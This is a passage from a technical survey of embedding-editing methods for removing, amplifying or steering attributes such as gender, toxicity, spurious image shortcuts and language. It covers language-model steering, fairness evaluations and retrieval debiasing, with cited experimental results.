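Sun and colleagues tested how much such a projection helps similarity search. When they kept only ten dimensions derived from a linear probe, the score for identifying a chat model's character from similar embeddings rose from 0.77 to 0.91 for Llama, from 0.56 to 0.66 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.71 for Mistral. But a similar projection for the sentiment of single sentences changed the scores by −0.06 to +0.01. The projection helps only if a linear probe can find information that cosine similarity misses.

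Rescaling a component by a nonzero $a$, like choosing between SAL and LEACE, makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights. The edit is reversible, so weights $w+(1/a-1)Pw$ on the edited embedding give the same scores as weights $w$ on the original. The same is true of a linear probe, so weakening an attribute doesn't partially erase it. For example, a probe retrained after the language component is halved can predict language as well as before.

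A penalty again makes a difference, because an amplified component needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. Suppose the training data consist of A, labelled positive, and a document at (−1, −1), labelled negative. Topic and language predict the label equally well. The smallest weights that give these documents scores of 1 and −1 are (0.5, 0.5), which give B a score of 0. Doubling topic changes the smallest weights to (0.4, 0.2), so the classifier relies mainly on topic and gives B a score of $2\times0.4-0.2=0.6$.

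A frozen classifier can't adjust its weights to compensate for amplification. If its weights are (0.5, 0.5), doubling the topic component raises its score for B from 0 to 0.5. So amplification can affect distances, penalised training and frozen classifiers.

### Strengthening task information during training

An early method changed the angles between embeddings while the network was still learning. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, added two terms to the training loss:

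$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\alpha R_{\text{push}}+\beta R_{\text{pull}}$$

$R_{\text{push}}$ is the average absolute cosine similarity between the embeddings of inputs with the same value of the unwanted attribute, so reducing it makes those embeddings closer to orthogonal. $R_{\text{pull}}$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of inputs that share a task label but differ in the attribute. It excludes pairs that share both because the network could reduce the term for those pairs by encoding the attribute.

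EnD was tested on images of handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour. When 99.7% of the training images followed this pattern, an ordinary network classified 33.4% of the digits correctly in a test set with random colours. Pushing alone raised this to 45.7%, pulling alone to 75.4%, and both together to 83.7%. When 99.9% followed it, using both raised accuracy from 10.4%, about the level of guessing, to 52.3%.

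Pulling helped more, but it depends on the few images that break the pattern, because without them there are no pairs to pull together. The pulling and pushing terms also conflict. If the embeddings of all images of a digit point in the same direction regardless of colour, then so do those of any two images of that digit with the same colour, which increases $R_{\text{push}}$.

EnD also worked on real images. In detecting blond hair in CelebA, it raised accuracy on faces that went against the link between hair colour and gender from 52.5% to 87.5%. Tartaglione and colleagues then trained a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays from two Italian hospitals, one supplying mostly positive cases and the other mostly negative ones. EnD raised the share of healthy patients correctly identified at the first hospital from 59.3% to 76.3%, and the share of sick patients correctly identified at the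 second from 52.1% to 68.4%. These tests show that the networks relied less on the spurious correlation, but not how much of the attribute could still be read from their embeddings.

### Amplifying the bias itself

*Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2025) proposes amplifying the unwanted information first to make it easier to deal with. Its method, DAB-GNN, is for graph neural networks, which embed people or other items using the links between them. Each layer combines an item's embedding with those of its neighbours.

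DAB-GNN builds three embeddings for each person:

- **Attributes.** The first network links people with similar recorded attributes, such as income, and combines their embeddings. This reinforces what similar people have in common.
- **Structure.** A second network uses the real links, such as friendships, but starts from random numbers instead of the recorded attributes.
- **Interaction.** A small network combines the first two embeddings, and the method subtracts both of them from the result.

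Repeatedly combining neighbours' embeddings produces the amplification, so there is no adjustable factor like $a$. One training term pushes the three embeddings apart, and another brings the two social groups' distributions closer within each embedding. The classifier then receives all three embeddings.

Tests on five datasets compared DAB-GNN with ten other methods. On records of 18,876 defendants, with race as the sensitive attribute, an ordinary three-layer network predicted bail decisions with 83.7% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 8.1 points. DAB-GNN had 90.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.7 points. Some of the other methods did as well on other datasets. In predicting credit card defaults, for example, one had a gap of 0.40 points, compared with DAB-GNN's 0.44, at nearly the same accuracy.

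The next table shows the parity gap, in points, after Lee and colleagues removed individual parts of the method:

| Version | Basketball salaries | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Without attribute embedding | 6.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Without structure embedding | 6.0 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Without interaction embedding | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Without bringing groups together | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

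Every part helped, but no version kept the three embeddings while switching off the amplification. The experiments therefore support treating the sources of bias separately and aligning the groups, but they don't show whether amplifying the bias helps. The basketball results are also uncertain because that dataset has only 403 players, a quarter of them in the test set.

### Steering a frozen language model

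*Steering* changes the strength or value of an attribute in an embedding instead of deleting it. In language models, it usually means editing the embeddings at one layer and letting the frozen later layers process the result. A common form adds the same vector to every embedding:

$$x' = x+s\,d$$

where $d$ is a direction and $s$ the strength. This leaves all differences between embeddings unchanged, so it has no effect on Euclidean distances or on a retrained linear classifier. It works only because the later layers are frozen.

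Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 directions from a sparse autoencoder. Strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in a test of general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside this range. In an example from Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse, and the direction came from a feature active in discussions of gender bias. At strength 0, the model offered versions with "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and explained that most nurses have been women. At 12, it ignored the nurse and discussed men in elementary teaching.

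Anthropic measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. Increasing the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, and strengthening the feature may have effects the label doesn't describe.

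Such side effects were common. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while strengthening a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. But prompts had similar side effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to support abortion rights generally, and 51.5% when told to oppose abortion generally.

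Later work found a problem with the bias score itself. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "cannot be determined". Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the score on these ambiguous questions is

$$\text{score}=r\,(2p-1)$$

where $r$ is the share of questions for which the model names a group, and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If $r=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, the score is 0.36. Halving $r$ halves the score, even if the model's preference for the stereotype stays the same.

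Steering the language model Qwen2.5-7B along a direction calculated from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers lowered its bias score on ambiguous questions in all 11 categories. On questions with a clear answer, where the score ignores "cannot be determined" responses, it fell in only eight. In the six categories where this was measured, steering switched the model's answer to "cannot be determined" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions whose text contained the answer. Accuracy on questions about religion fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

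The edit was also much stronger than a deletion. Li and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times the component, so $a=1-\alpha$ in the scaling formula. Their main setting, $\alpha=8$, gives $a=-7$, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. At this strength, Qwen's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.6 to 57.4. The perplexity of the language model Mistral-7B rose only from 14.0 to 14.1.

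They call the Qwen experiment a stress test. Changes in how often the model named a group explained more than half of the change in the score in only 17% of 99 configurations. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering reduced the preference for stereotyped answers in all six categories tested, with little change in how often the model named a group. The problem could still affect Anthropic's results, where strengthening a "neutrality" feature lowered the bias scores but also slightly reduced accuracy, as one would expect if the model chose "cannot be determined" too often.

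The evidence on whether steering is worth its side effects is mixed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that steering reduced bias against the dialect in all six language models tested, by 7% to 21% on one measure, while a light form of retraining reduced it by 3% to 10%. The steered models largely kept their fluency in standard English, but they still often continued African American English text in standard English.

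Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two versions of Gemma-2. They measured how well each method made the model express 500 varied concepts, and how it affected the model's fluency, abilities, safety and social bias. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. No steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt did without causing more side effects. Most of the concepts had nothing to do with bias, so the ranking might differ for debiasing, but any steering method should still have to beat prompting.

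### Decoding with another attribute value

The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues can change an attribute's value without a hand-picked direction. *Concept conversion* takes the encoder's attribute-free output $e(x)$ and decodes it with a different attribute value $a'$:

$$x'=d(e(x),\,a')$$

In the earlier example, men are at −1 and 1, women are at −3 and 3, and the encoder keeps only the sign. Decoding the man at 1 with "woman" gives 3. Adding a constant to the men's embeddings can't make them match the women's, because the groups differ only in spread.

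Simai and colleagues prove that conversion changes only the attribute if reconstruction is perfect, independence is perfect, and their assumption about rearranged content values holds. That assumption fails in this example, where an encoder that reversed the sign for women would convert the man at 1 to −3.

They tested conversion on toxic text written by the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the whole embedding at every word would let reconstruction errors build up, so they added only the difference between two decoded versions:

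$$h'=h+\beta\left[d(e(h),\text{non-toxic})-d(e(h),\text{toxic})\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model's final-layer embedding and $\beta$ is the strength. The table compares the results with those of a linear method that matches the groups' averages and covariances. Topicality measures how similar the continuation is to the prompt.

| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
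| Conversion, $\beta=1$ | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Linear matching, weak | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Conversion, $\beta=2$ | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| Linear matching, medium | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Conversion, $\beta=3$ | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |
| Linear matching, strong | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |

Conversion with $\beta=1$ cut toxicity by more than half and raised perplexity by about 11%. Its advantage over linear matching was small at this strength. At higher strengths the two methods reduced toxicity about equally, but conversion kept perplexity lower. Stronger conversion also made the text less relevant to the prompt.

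### Steering towards a bias

Swapping "toxic" and "non-toxic" in the formula would steer the model towards toxic text. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which applies to any method with an adjustable strength or value. Steering can also increase bias unintentionally, as it did with Anthropic's gender bias feature.

Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, found a more serious case in SteerViT, which adds trained layers to a frozen image network so that a text prompt can direct the network to part of an image. They gave SteerViT grids of four faces and recorded which face got the strongest response. When a grid showed two men and two women and the prompt was "the person", a man got the strongest response 84.6% of the time. With steering switched off, the figure was about 45%.

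When the four people differed in race, prompts about crime selected the Black person more often than prompts about occupations did. The difference grew from 1.7 percentage points at a steering strength of 0.3 to 5.5 at 0.6, 8.5 at 0.8 and 9.2 at full strength. Some growth was inevitable, since the prompt has no effect at strength zero. But the frozen text encoder did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupation words, which suggests that the association came from the added layers. Giving the crime prompts to only the last two of the six added layers, and "the person" to the other four, reproduced 93% of the difference.

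Azizi and colleagues then retrained the added layers on images that differed only in a protected attribute, and allowed the model to select nobody. This reduced the difference at full strength from 9.2 to 1.4 points.

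## Deciding what to remove when the bias is unlabelled or misidentified

Most of the methods so far need someone to name the unwanted attribute and label examples of it. LEACE, for instance, can equalise the average embeddings of men and women only if each example is labelled by group. He and colleagues erase an attribute separately within each task class, which requires both an attribute label and a task label for every example used to calculate the edit.

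Many organisations don't have these labels because of privacy constraints, legal restrictions or missing records (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*). Collecting labels also costs money, and someone has to choose the categories, which differ across cultures and legal systems, as *MUtE* (2026) notes.

Where labels exist, they may be guesses. In experiments on question-and-answer websites, Shao and colleagues inferred gender by comparing users' display names with the names given to babies in England and Wales since 1996. Many of these users were presumably born earlier or elsewhere. After dropping ambiguous names and balancing the groups, the researchers had gender labels for only 5,788 training answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, compared with 139,952 labelled for the author's reputation. An edit based on such labels removes whatever the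 names indicate, which may not match gender.

### Matching labels to examples

Sometimes people know how common each attribute value is but not who has it. A company might learn from an anonymous survey that 40% of its users are women, for example. AMSAL, introduced by Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, tries to work out the missing labels while it looks for the directions to remove:

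1. It assigns attribute values to the embeddings at random.
2. It finds the directions that covary most with the assigned values, as SAL does.
3. It reassigns the values to fit the embeddings along these directions as well as possible, while keeping the share of each value close to the known one.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 100 times, then projects out the directions.

With enough data, the correct assignment is very likely to give a stronger covariance than a random one, but another assignment may give an even stronger covariance. Suppose four biographies are at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate holds profession and the second holds gender. AMSAL has to label two of them +1 and two −1. It searches for the labels that give the longest vector when each embedding is multiplied by its label and the results are added. Splitting by gender gives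 (0, 4), while splitting by profession gives (12, 0), so AMSAL would remove profession instead of gender.

AMSAL worked well when the attribute dominated the embeddings. It recovered every label for 15,000 word embeddings, but this task was easy because the words were those furthest along the direction from "he" to "she". On BERT embeddings of biographies, it recovered 85% of the gender labels, while *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, recovered all of them. The true-positive-rate gap fell only from 20 to 18 points, but SAL did no better with the real labels. With FastText embeddings, only about 55% of the assigned labels were correct, and the gap fell from 20 to 17 points, compared with 12 with the real labels.

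The mistake in the invented example also happened in practice. Shao and colleagues tried to remove race from embeddings of DIAL tweets used to predict sentiment. The assigned labels agreed with race 55% to 59% of the time but with sentiment 74% to 76% of the time. Removing the directions lowered sentiment accuracy from 77% to 52%, close to guessing, and widened the gap between the groups from 14 to 17 points.

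They report that the problem became much smaller when 80% of the tweets had the same sentiment, because the two attributes were then split in different proportions. But AMSAL lowered the task's F1 score, averaged over the two sentiments, from 0.66 to 0.49, and always giving the more common answer would score 0.44. Their suggestion to compare the assigned labels with the task labels before editing is more useful, because if the two agree closely, the edit will probably damage task performance.

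### Using people's descriptions of themselves

H-SAL, the method in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replaces labels with free text. Many websites let users write a short profile, which often gives clues to their country, occupation or seniority. If $x_i$ is the embedding of an answer and $h_i$ is the embedding of its author's profile, H-SAL calculates

$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,h_i^{\top}$$

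When both sets of embeddings are centred, $\Omega$ contains their covariances. As in SAL, singular value decomposition then gives the $k$ directions to remove, which here are the directions in the answer embeddings that covary most with the profile embeddings. A profile embedding can yield hundreds of directions, compared with only a few from a label with a few values.

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange communities: Stack Overflow, Mathematics, Super User (about computers) and English. The task was to predict whether an answer scored at least two or three points, depending on the community. No user appeared in both the training and test data. The gap in the next table combines the differences in true positive rate for helpful and unhelpful answers. All figures are averages over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a linear classifier retrained after each edit.

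| Attribute and community | Gap in points: unedited | SAL with labels | H-SAL | Accuracy: unedited | SAL with labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.2% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 60.9% | 57.1% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
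| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and community, the same gap in two and a larger one in five. Surprisingly, profiles worked better than the labels themselves. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label is a coarse summary, while a profile contains many related clues.

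Another reason is that H-SAL removed more of the embedding. It deleted 50 directions, while SAL deleted only about as many as the attribute had values. When H-SAL deleted only five directions, it beat SAL in seven of the 20 combinations, and in none of the eight for reputation and engagement. Some differences are also too small to interpret. For gender on Super User, where the test set had only 376 answers, the 95% intervals ran from about 4 to 22 points before and after the edit.

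H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Deleting 50 random directions usually lowered it by less than half a point, so the directions that answers share with profiles must contain information about helpfulness. Expertise is a likely example, since it affects both what people write about themselves and how good their answers are.

Shao and colleagues also relied on labels to choose 50 directions, because they picked the number that reduced the gaps most in their experiments. Someone without labels could stop where the singular values drop sharply, or limit the loss of accuracy, but they could not measure the remaining gaps.

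### When the proxy fails

Profiles did worse than labels for engagement in the English community. Shao and colleagues suggest that users there may say little in their profiles about how active they are. This is doubtful, because in their own probes the profiles predicted engagement with 66% to 67% accuracy. That is about the same as on Stack Overflow, where H-SAL and SAL both reduced the gap to 0.5 points. Part of the difference in the English community may be chance, since the intervals for the two methods overlap.

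A profile can also predict an attribute without helping to remove it. H-SAL removes an attribute only if it lies along directions that answers and profiles share. Suppose the answers have one coordinate for seniority and one for country, and the profiles describe only seniority. If seniority and country are independent, H-SAL deletes the seniority coordinate and leaves the country coordinate unchanged.

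Shao and colleagues show how strong the links must be to give any guarantee. Suppose some quantity in the profiles has correlation $a$ with a direction in the answers and correlation $b$ with the attribute. If none of the three correlations is negative, the correlation between the answers and the attribute along that direction is at least

$$\max\!\left(0,\;ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\right)$$

The proof treats correlations as cosines of angles and uses the fact that the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to a third. When $a=b=0.9$, the bound is 0.62. When both are 0.7, it is zero, so removing the direction may remove nothing about the attribute. Even a high bound applies only to the deleted direction, and other directions may also encode the attribute.

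For country in the English community, the proxy is probably not the problem, because using the labels did not help either. The averages also combine opposite results, since H-SAL reduced the gap from 13.0 to 6.3 points with BERT but increased it from 6.5 to 10.9 with Llama.

### Asking a language model to name the bias

With AMSAL and H-SAL, people must still decide which attribute matters or which text to use as a substitute. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this decision. The user supplies the class names, such as "landbird" and "waterbird", and the language model lists features that might be spuriously linked to them, such as land and water backgrounds. It then writes descriptions of scenes that combine each class with each feature.

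PRISM embeds the descriptions with CLIP and learns a linear map that minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same class}}\,(1-s)\;+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same feature}}\max(0,\,s-m)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two mapped descriptions. The first average covers pairs with the same class but different spurious features, and brings them together. The second covers pairs with different classes but the same feature, and pushes them apart until their similarity is at most $m$ (0.6 worked best). The method needs no photographs for training, because CLIP places images and text in the same space.

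In the original tests, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on the bird photographs and from 72.8% to 84.0% on blond hair in CelebA. The gains on birds were smaller in later tests. For example, Mertia and colleagues measured an increase from 39.6% to 67.9% with a similar version of CLIP.

Accuracy depends heavily on which language model lists the biases. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. Unedited CLIP reached 72.8%, so editing with a poor list of biases can be worse than not editing. Newer language models might write better lists, but they would still have to guess from the class names which biases a particular set of photographs contains.

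### Two shortcuts at once

Most tests of these methods involve one known spurious correlation. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training data, 95% of the cars have a matching background (for example, an alley for an urban car) and 95% have a matching object (a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car). Only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have neither a matching background nor a matching object.

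A simple model shows why removing one shortcut can increase reliance on the other. Suppose a classifier receives three signals, each coded 1 for urban and −1 for country. The car's appearance is right 90% of the time, and the background and object are each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Signals available | Car | Background | Object |
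|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.197 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Background deleted | 0.316 | – | 0.673 |

An urban car in an alley next to a cow scores 0.197 with all three signals, because the background mostly offsets the cow. The classifier correctly labels the car as urban. Without the background signal, the score falls to 0.316 − 0.673 ≈ −0.36, and the classifier mislabels the car as a country car. Deleting one shortcut has made the classifier worse on images where the other shortcut is misleading.

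The same trade-off occurs in real networks. The supplement to the published version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), tests JTT, which trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the images the first misclassified. JTT retrains the whole network instead of editing frozen embeddings. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when a shortcut is misleading.

| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
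|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Each version of JTT reduced reliance on one shortcut and increased reliance on the other, though both versions helped when the two shortcuts were misleading at once. Li and colleagues had more success using images in which they had swapped the backgrounds or objects. Their method reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But it requires knowing both shortcuts, and the third drop was still 43.3 points when the main network stayed frozen.

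### Testing PRISM on two shortcuts

Mertia and colleagues applied several edits to frozen CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars. They classified the images either by comparing them with captions or by training a linear classifier on the edited embeddings. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for which both shortcuts mislead.

| Edit | Comparison with captions | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
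| None | 0.00% | 38.71% |
| PRISM | 1.61% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, told the true biases | 30.65% | 17.74% |
| FairerCLIP, told the biases | 58.06% | 8.06% |
| SEMi | 61.29% | – |
| Confusable pairs | 81.18% | 81.18% |

FairerCLIP reduces the statistical dependence between the embeddings and a named attribute. SEMi, the sparse-autoencoder method, edits only captions, so it cannot affect a classifier trained on images.

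Mertia and colleagues emphasise that a plain linear classifier scored 38.71% and PRISM only 3.23%. The test set has 500 images in eight groups, so these percentages correspond to about 24 and 2 correct answers out of 62. The difference is large, but it applies only to the trained classifier. With captions, for which PRISM was designed, it improved on unedited CLIP, and giving it the true biases helped much more. However, unedited CLIP with captions scored only 50% on the whole test set, the same as guessing, and the plain classifier did better than PRISM did with either a trained classifier or captions.

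Part of the problem was that the language model had to infer the biases from the class names. It could reasonably infer that city cars appear on city streets, but not that someone had pasted cows and fire hydrants next to the cars. This doesn't explain why PRISM still trailed the plain classifier when Mertia and colleagues specified both shortcuts.

They suggest that the cause is an overlap between the two biases. The directions for background and object, calculated from text, have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. But overlap should make the problem smaller. Removing one direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx81\%$ of the other's length, whereas it would leave the full length if the two were perpendicular. An edit that removes both directions also works at any angle between them.

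The other results fit a different explanation that Mertia and colleagues also mention, which is that the edit destroyed information about the cars. With the true biases, PRISM lowered the trained classifier's overall accuracy from 81.2% to 67.9%. The classifier's worst accuracy fell from 68.6% to 49.2% on images with a misleading background, and from 65.3% to 45.2% on images with a misleading object. If PRISM had just replaced one shortcut with the other, one of these two worst accuracies should have risen.

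The descriptions supplied to PRISM may have contributed to this loss. The type of vehicle defines the classes in UrbanCars, but Mertia and colleagues let it vary freely within each class, as if it were incidental like colour or lighting. One of their descriptions of an urban car includes an SUV, which the dataset counts as a country car. Training on such text could lead PRISM to discard information needed to tell the classes apart. The experiment therefore shows that naming the biases correctly is not enough, but it isn't a fair test of how PRISM would perform with accurate descriptions.

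PRISM often helped when there was only one shortcut. On BAR, a set of photographs of actions in typical places, it raised the trained classifier's worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7% when 1% of the training images broke the pattern. But on the bird photographs, PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%.

### Finding the bias from confusable pairs

Mertia and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It looks for images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all pairs of images from different classes share the background type, the object type or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 pairs whose similarity exceeded the chosen threshold. An urban car and a country car are easy to confuse when both are on a forest road beside a cow.

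The method then learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the map, it minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{confusable}}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same class}}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

Each pair stops affecting the map once it passes its margin. Because the method uses only class labels and similarities, it can address both shortcuts at once. With a trained linear classifier, it raised accuracy on the worst doubly misleading group from 38.71% to 81.18%, and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%. In single runs, accuracy on that group was 83.9% with both the pushing and pulling terms, 48.4% with pushing alone and 6.5% with pulling alone.

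The result with captions is less certain. The main table gives an average of 81.18% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.28 points, but a single run in the supplement reached only 66.1%.

Like EnD, the method needs some images that break the correlation, since otherwise no two cars from different classes could share a background type. Mertia and colleagues also tuned the thresholds and margins on validation data for each dataset. The UrbanCars validation images contain no spurious correlation, and someone who didn't know about the bias would probably not have such a set.

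Choosing a different frozen model helped almost as much as editing the embeddings. A linear classifier on unedited embeddings from the image network DINOv3 scored 80.65% on the worst doubly misleading group. The method raised this only to 83.87%, or about two more images classified correctly.

### Several attributes and their intersections

Social attributes can interact like the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. *MUtE* warns that erasing one sensitive attribute may lead a model to use unprotected proxies, increasing bias against people who belong to several groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "debiasing paradox", in which reducing bias against a group makes an already under-represented subgroup rarer. In its example, gender and childcare are correlated and can both lower pay. An employer that corrected only for gender might hire more women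 without children and fewer mothers.

Treating each attribute separately can also miss a bias completely. Suppose a classifier gives positive decisions to these shares of four equally large groups:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity for gender and race separately but still treat Black women and white men much worse than everyone else. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that such disparities can be severe in methods that meet the usual fairness criteria for each attribute, and that they grow with the number of attributes.

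Linear erasure has the same limitation. If one coordinate of an embedding is 1 for Black men and white women and −1 for everyone else, it has zero covariance with gender and with race. Erasing both attributes leaves it unchanged, and a linear classifier could use it to make the decisions in the table. To prevent this, one can treat each combination of race and gender as a separate category and equalise all four averages. Shao, Ziser and Cohen did the same with three age groups and two genders when predicting the sentiment of tweets. AMSAL reduced their measure of unevenness in the errors from 0.031 to 0.026 for age and from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender, while the average error rose only from 0.745 to 0.754 on a five-point scale.

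This approach becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and equalising their averages can require removing up to 1,023 directions, but a BERT embedding has only 768 dimensions. Many combinations would also contain too few people to estimate an average reliably.

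## Removing language and source from document search

Erasing gender from the biographies tended to lower accuracy, because gender helped to predict profession, but in document search, removing an attribute can improve the results. A French page about vaccines answers an English query on the subject just as well as an English page does, so language information in the embeddings mostly makes the results worse. Clustering has the same problem. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a political scientist wants to group senators' tweets and bill summaries by subject, but gets some clusters made up mostly of tweets and others mostly of bills.

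### Why texts from one source end up together

Embedding models for search learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Contrastive training* makes the two texts in a pair more similar to each other and less similar to the other texts in the same training batch. For a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ and non-matching documents $d^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

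where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings.

Developers often draw each batch from a single source so that the model has to learn differences in content. Fan and colleagues note that this can also place different sources in different regions of the embedding space. To see why, suppose that sharing a source adds a constant $k$ to the similarity of any two texts. In a single-source batch, every exponential in the formula is then multiplied by $e^k$. This factor cancels, so training does nothing to reduce $k$.

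Training on translations brings the embeddings of different languages closer together, but they remain distinguishable. In *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to identify which of 16 languages a text was in. It was 98.0% accurate on embeddings from the search model mContriever, and still 81.6% accurate on those from LaBSE, which had been trained on millions of translations.

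### Splitting a similarity score

Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum:

$$X=B_zZ+B_cC+B_uU+\varepsilon$$

$Z$ is the content of interest, $C$ is a known confounder such as language or source, $U$ covers unknown confounders, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The matrices $B$ translate each of these into directions in the embedding. The dot product of two documents is then

$$x_0^{\top}x_1=z_0^{\top}B_z^{\top}B_z\,z_1+c_0^{\top}B_c^{\top}B_c\,c_1+z_0^{\top}B_z^{\top}B_c\,c_1+c_0^{\top}B_c^{\top}B_z\,z_1+\dots$$

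where the dots stand for terms with $U$ or $\varepsilon$. Only the term with both $z_0$ and $z_1$ measures similarity of content. In the earlier example of a French query about vaccines, the language term put a French page about football ahead of an English page about vaccines.

If $Z$, $C$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, LEACE (the smallest edit that gives every group the same average embedding) removes all the terms that contain $C$. It does not remove unknown confounders. Fan and colleagues also warn that LEACE can distort the content term when content depends on the confounder.

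In an invented collection, half of the documents are bills and half are news articles. Taxes are the topic of 80% of the bills and 20% of the articles, and crime is the topic of the rest. Each embedding has a topic coordinate $t$ (1 for taxes, −1 for crime) and a source coordinate $s$ (1 for bills, −1 for articles). LEACE sends $(t,s)$ to $(t-0.6s,\,0)$, which moves a tax bill to 0.4, a tax article to 1.6 and a crime article to −0.4. The tax bill was closer to the tax article before the edit but is now closer to the crime article.

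### Results with ten embedding models

Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters, four of them multilingual. For each collection, they fitted LEACE using only each document's source or language, then applied it to the same collection. This test is realistic because anyone with such a collection could do the same without topic labels.

For clustering, they combined newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, each labelled with one of the same 21 subjects. They used *k*-means to form 21 clusters and measured *purity*, the share of documents that belong to the most common subject in their cluster.

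The search experiments used pairs of documents about the same event: summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, LexisNexis and Oyez; summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian; and news articles in English and other languages. Each paired document served as a query. *Recall at rank 1* is the share of queries for which the top result was the other document in the pair. Most collections also included documents whose counterparts were missing, as a real archive would.

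| Collection | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and news | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Bills, news and orders | GIST-small | Purity | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| Orders and news | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
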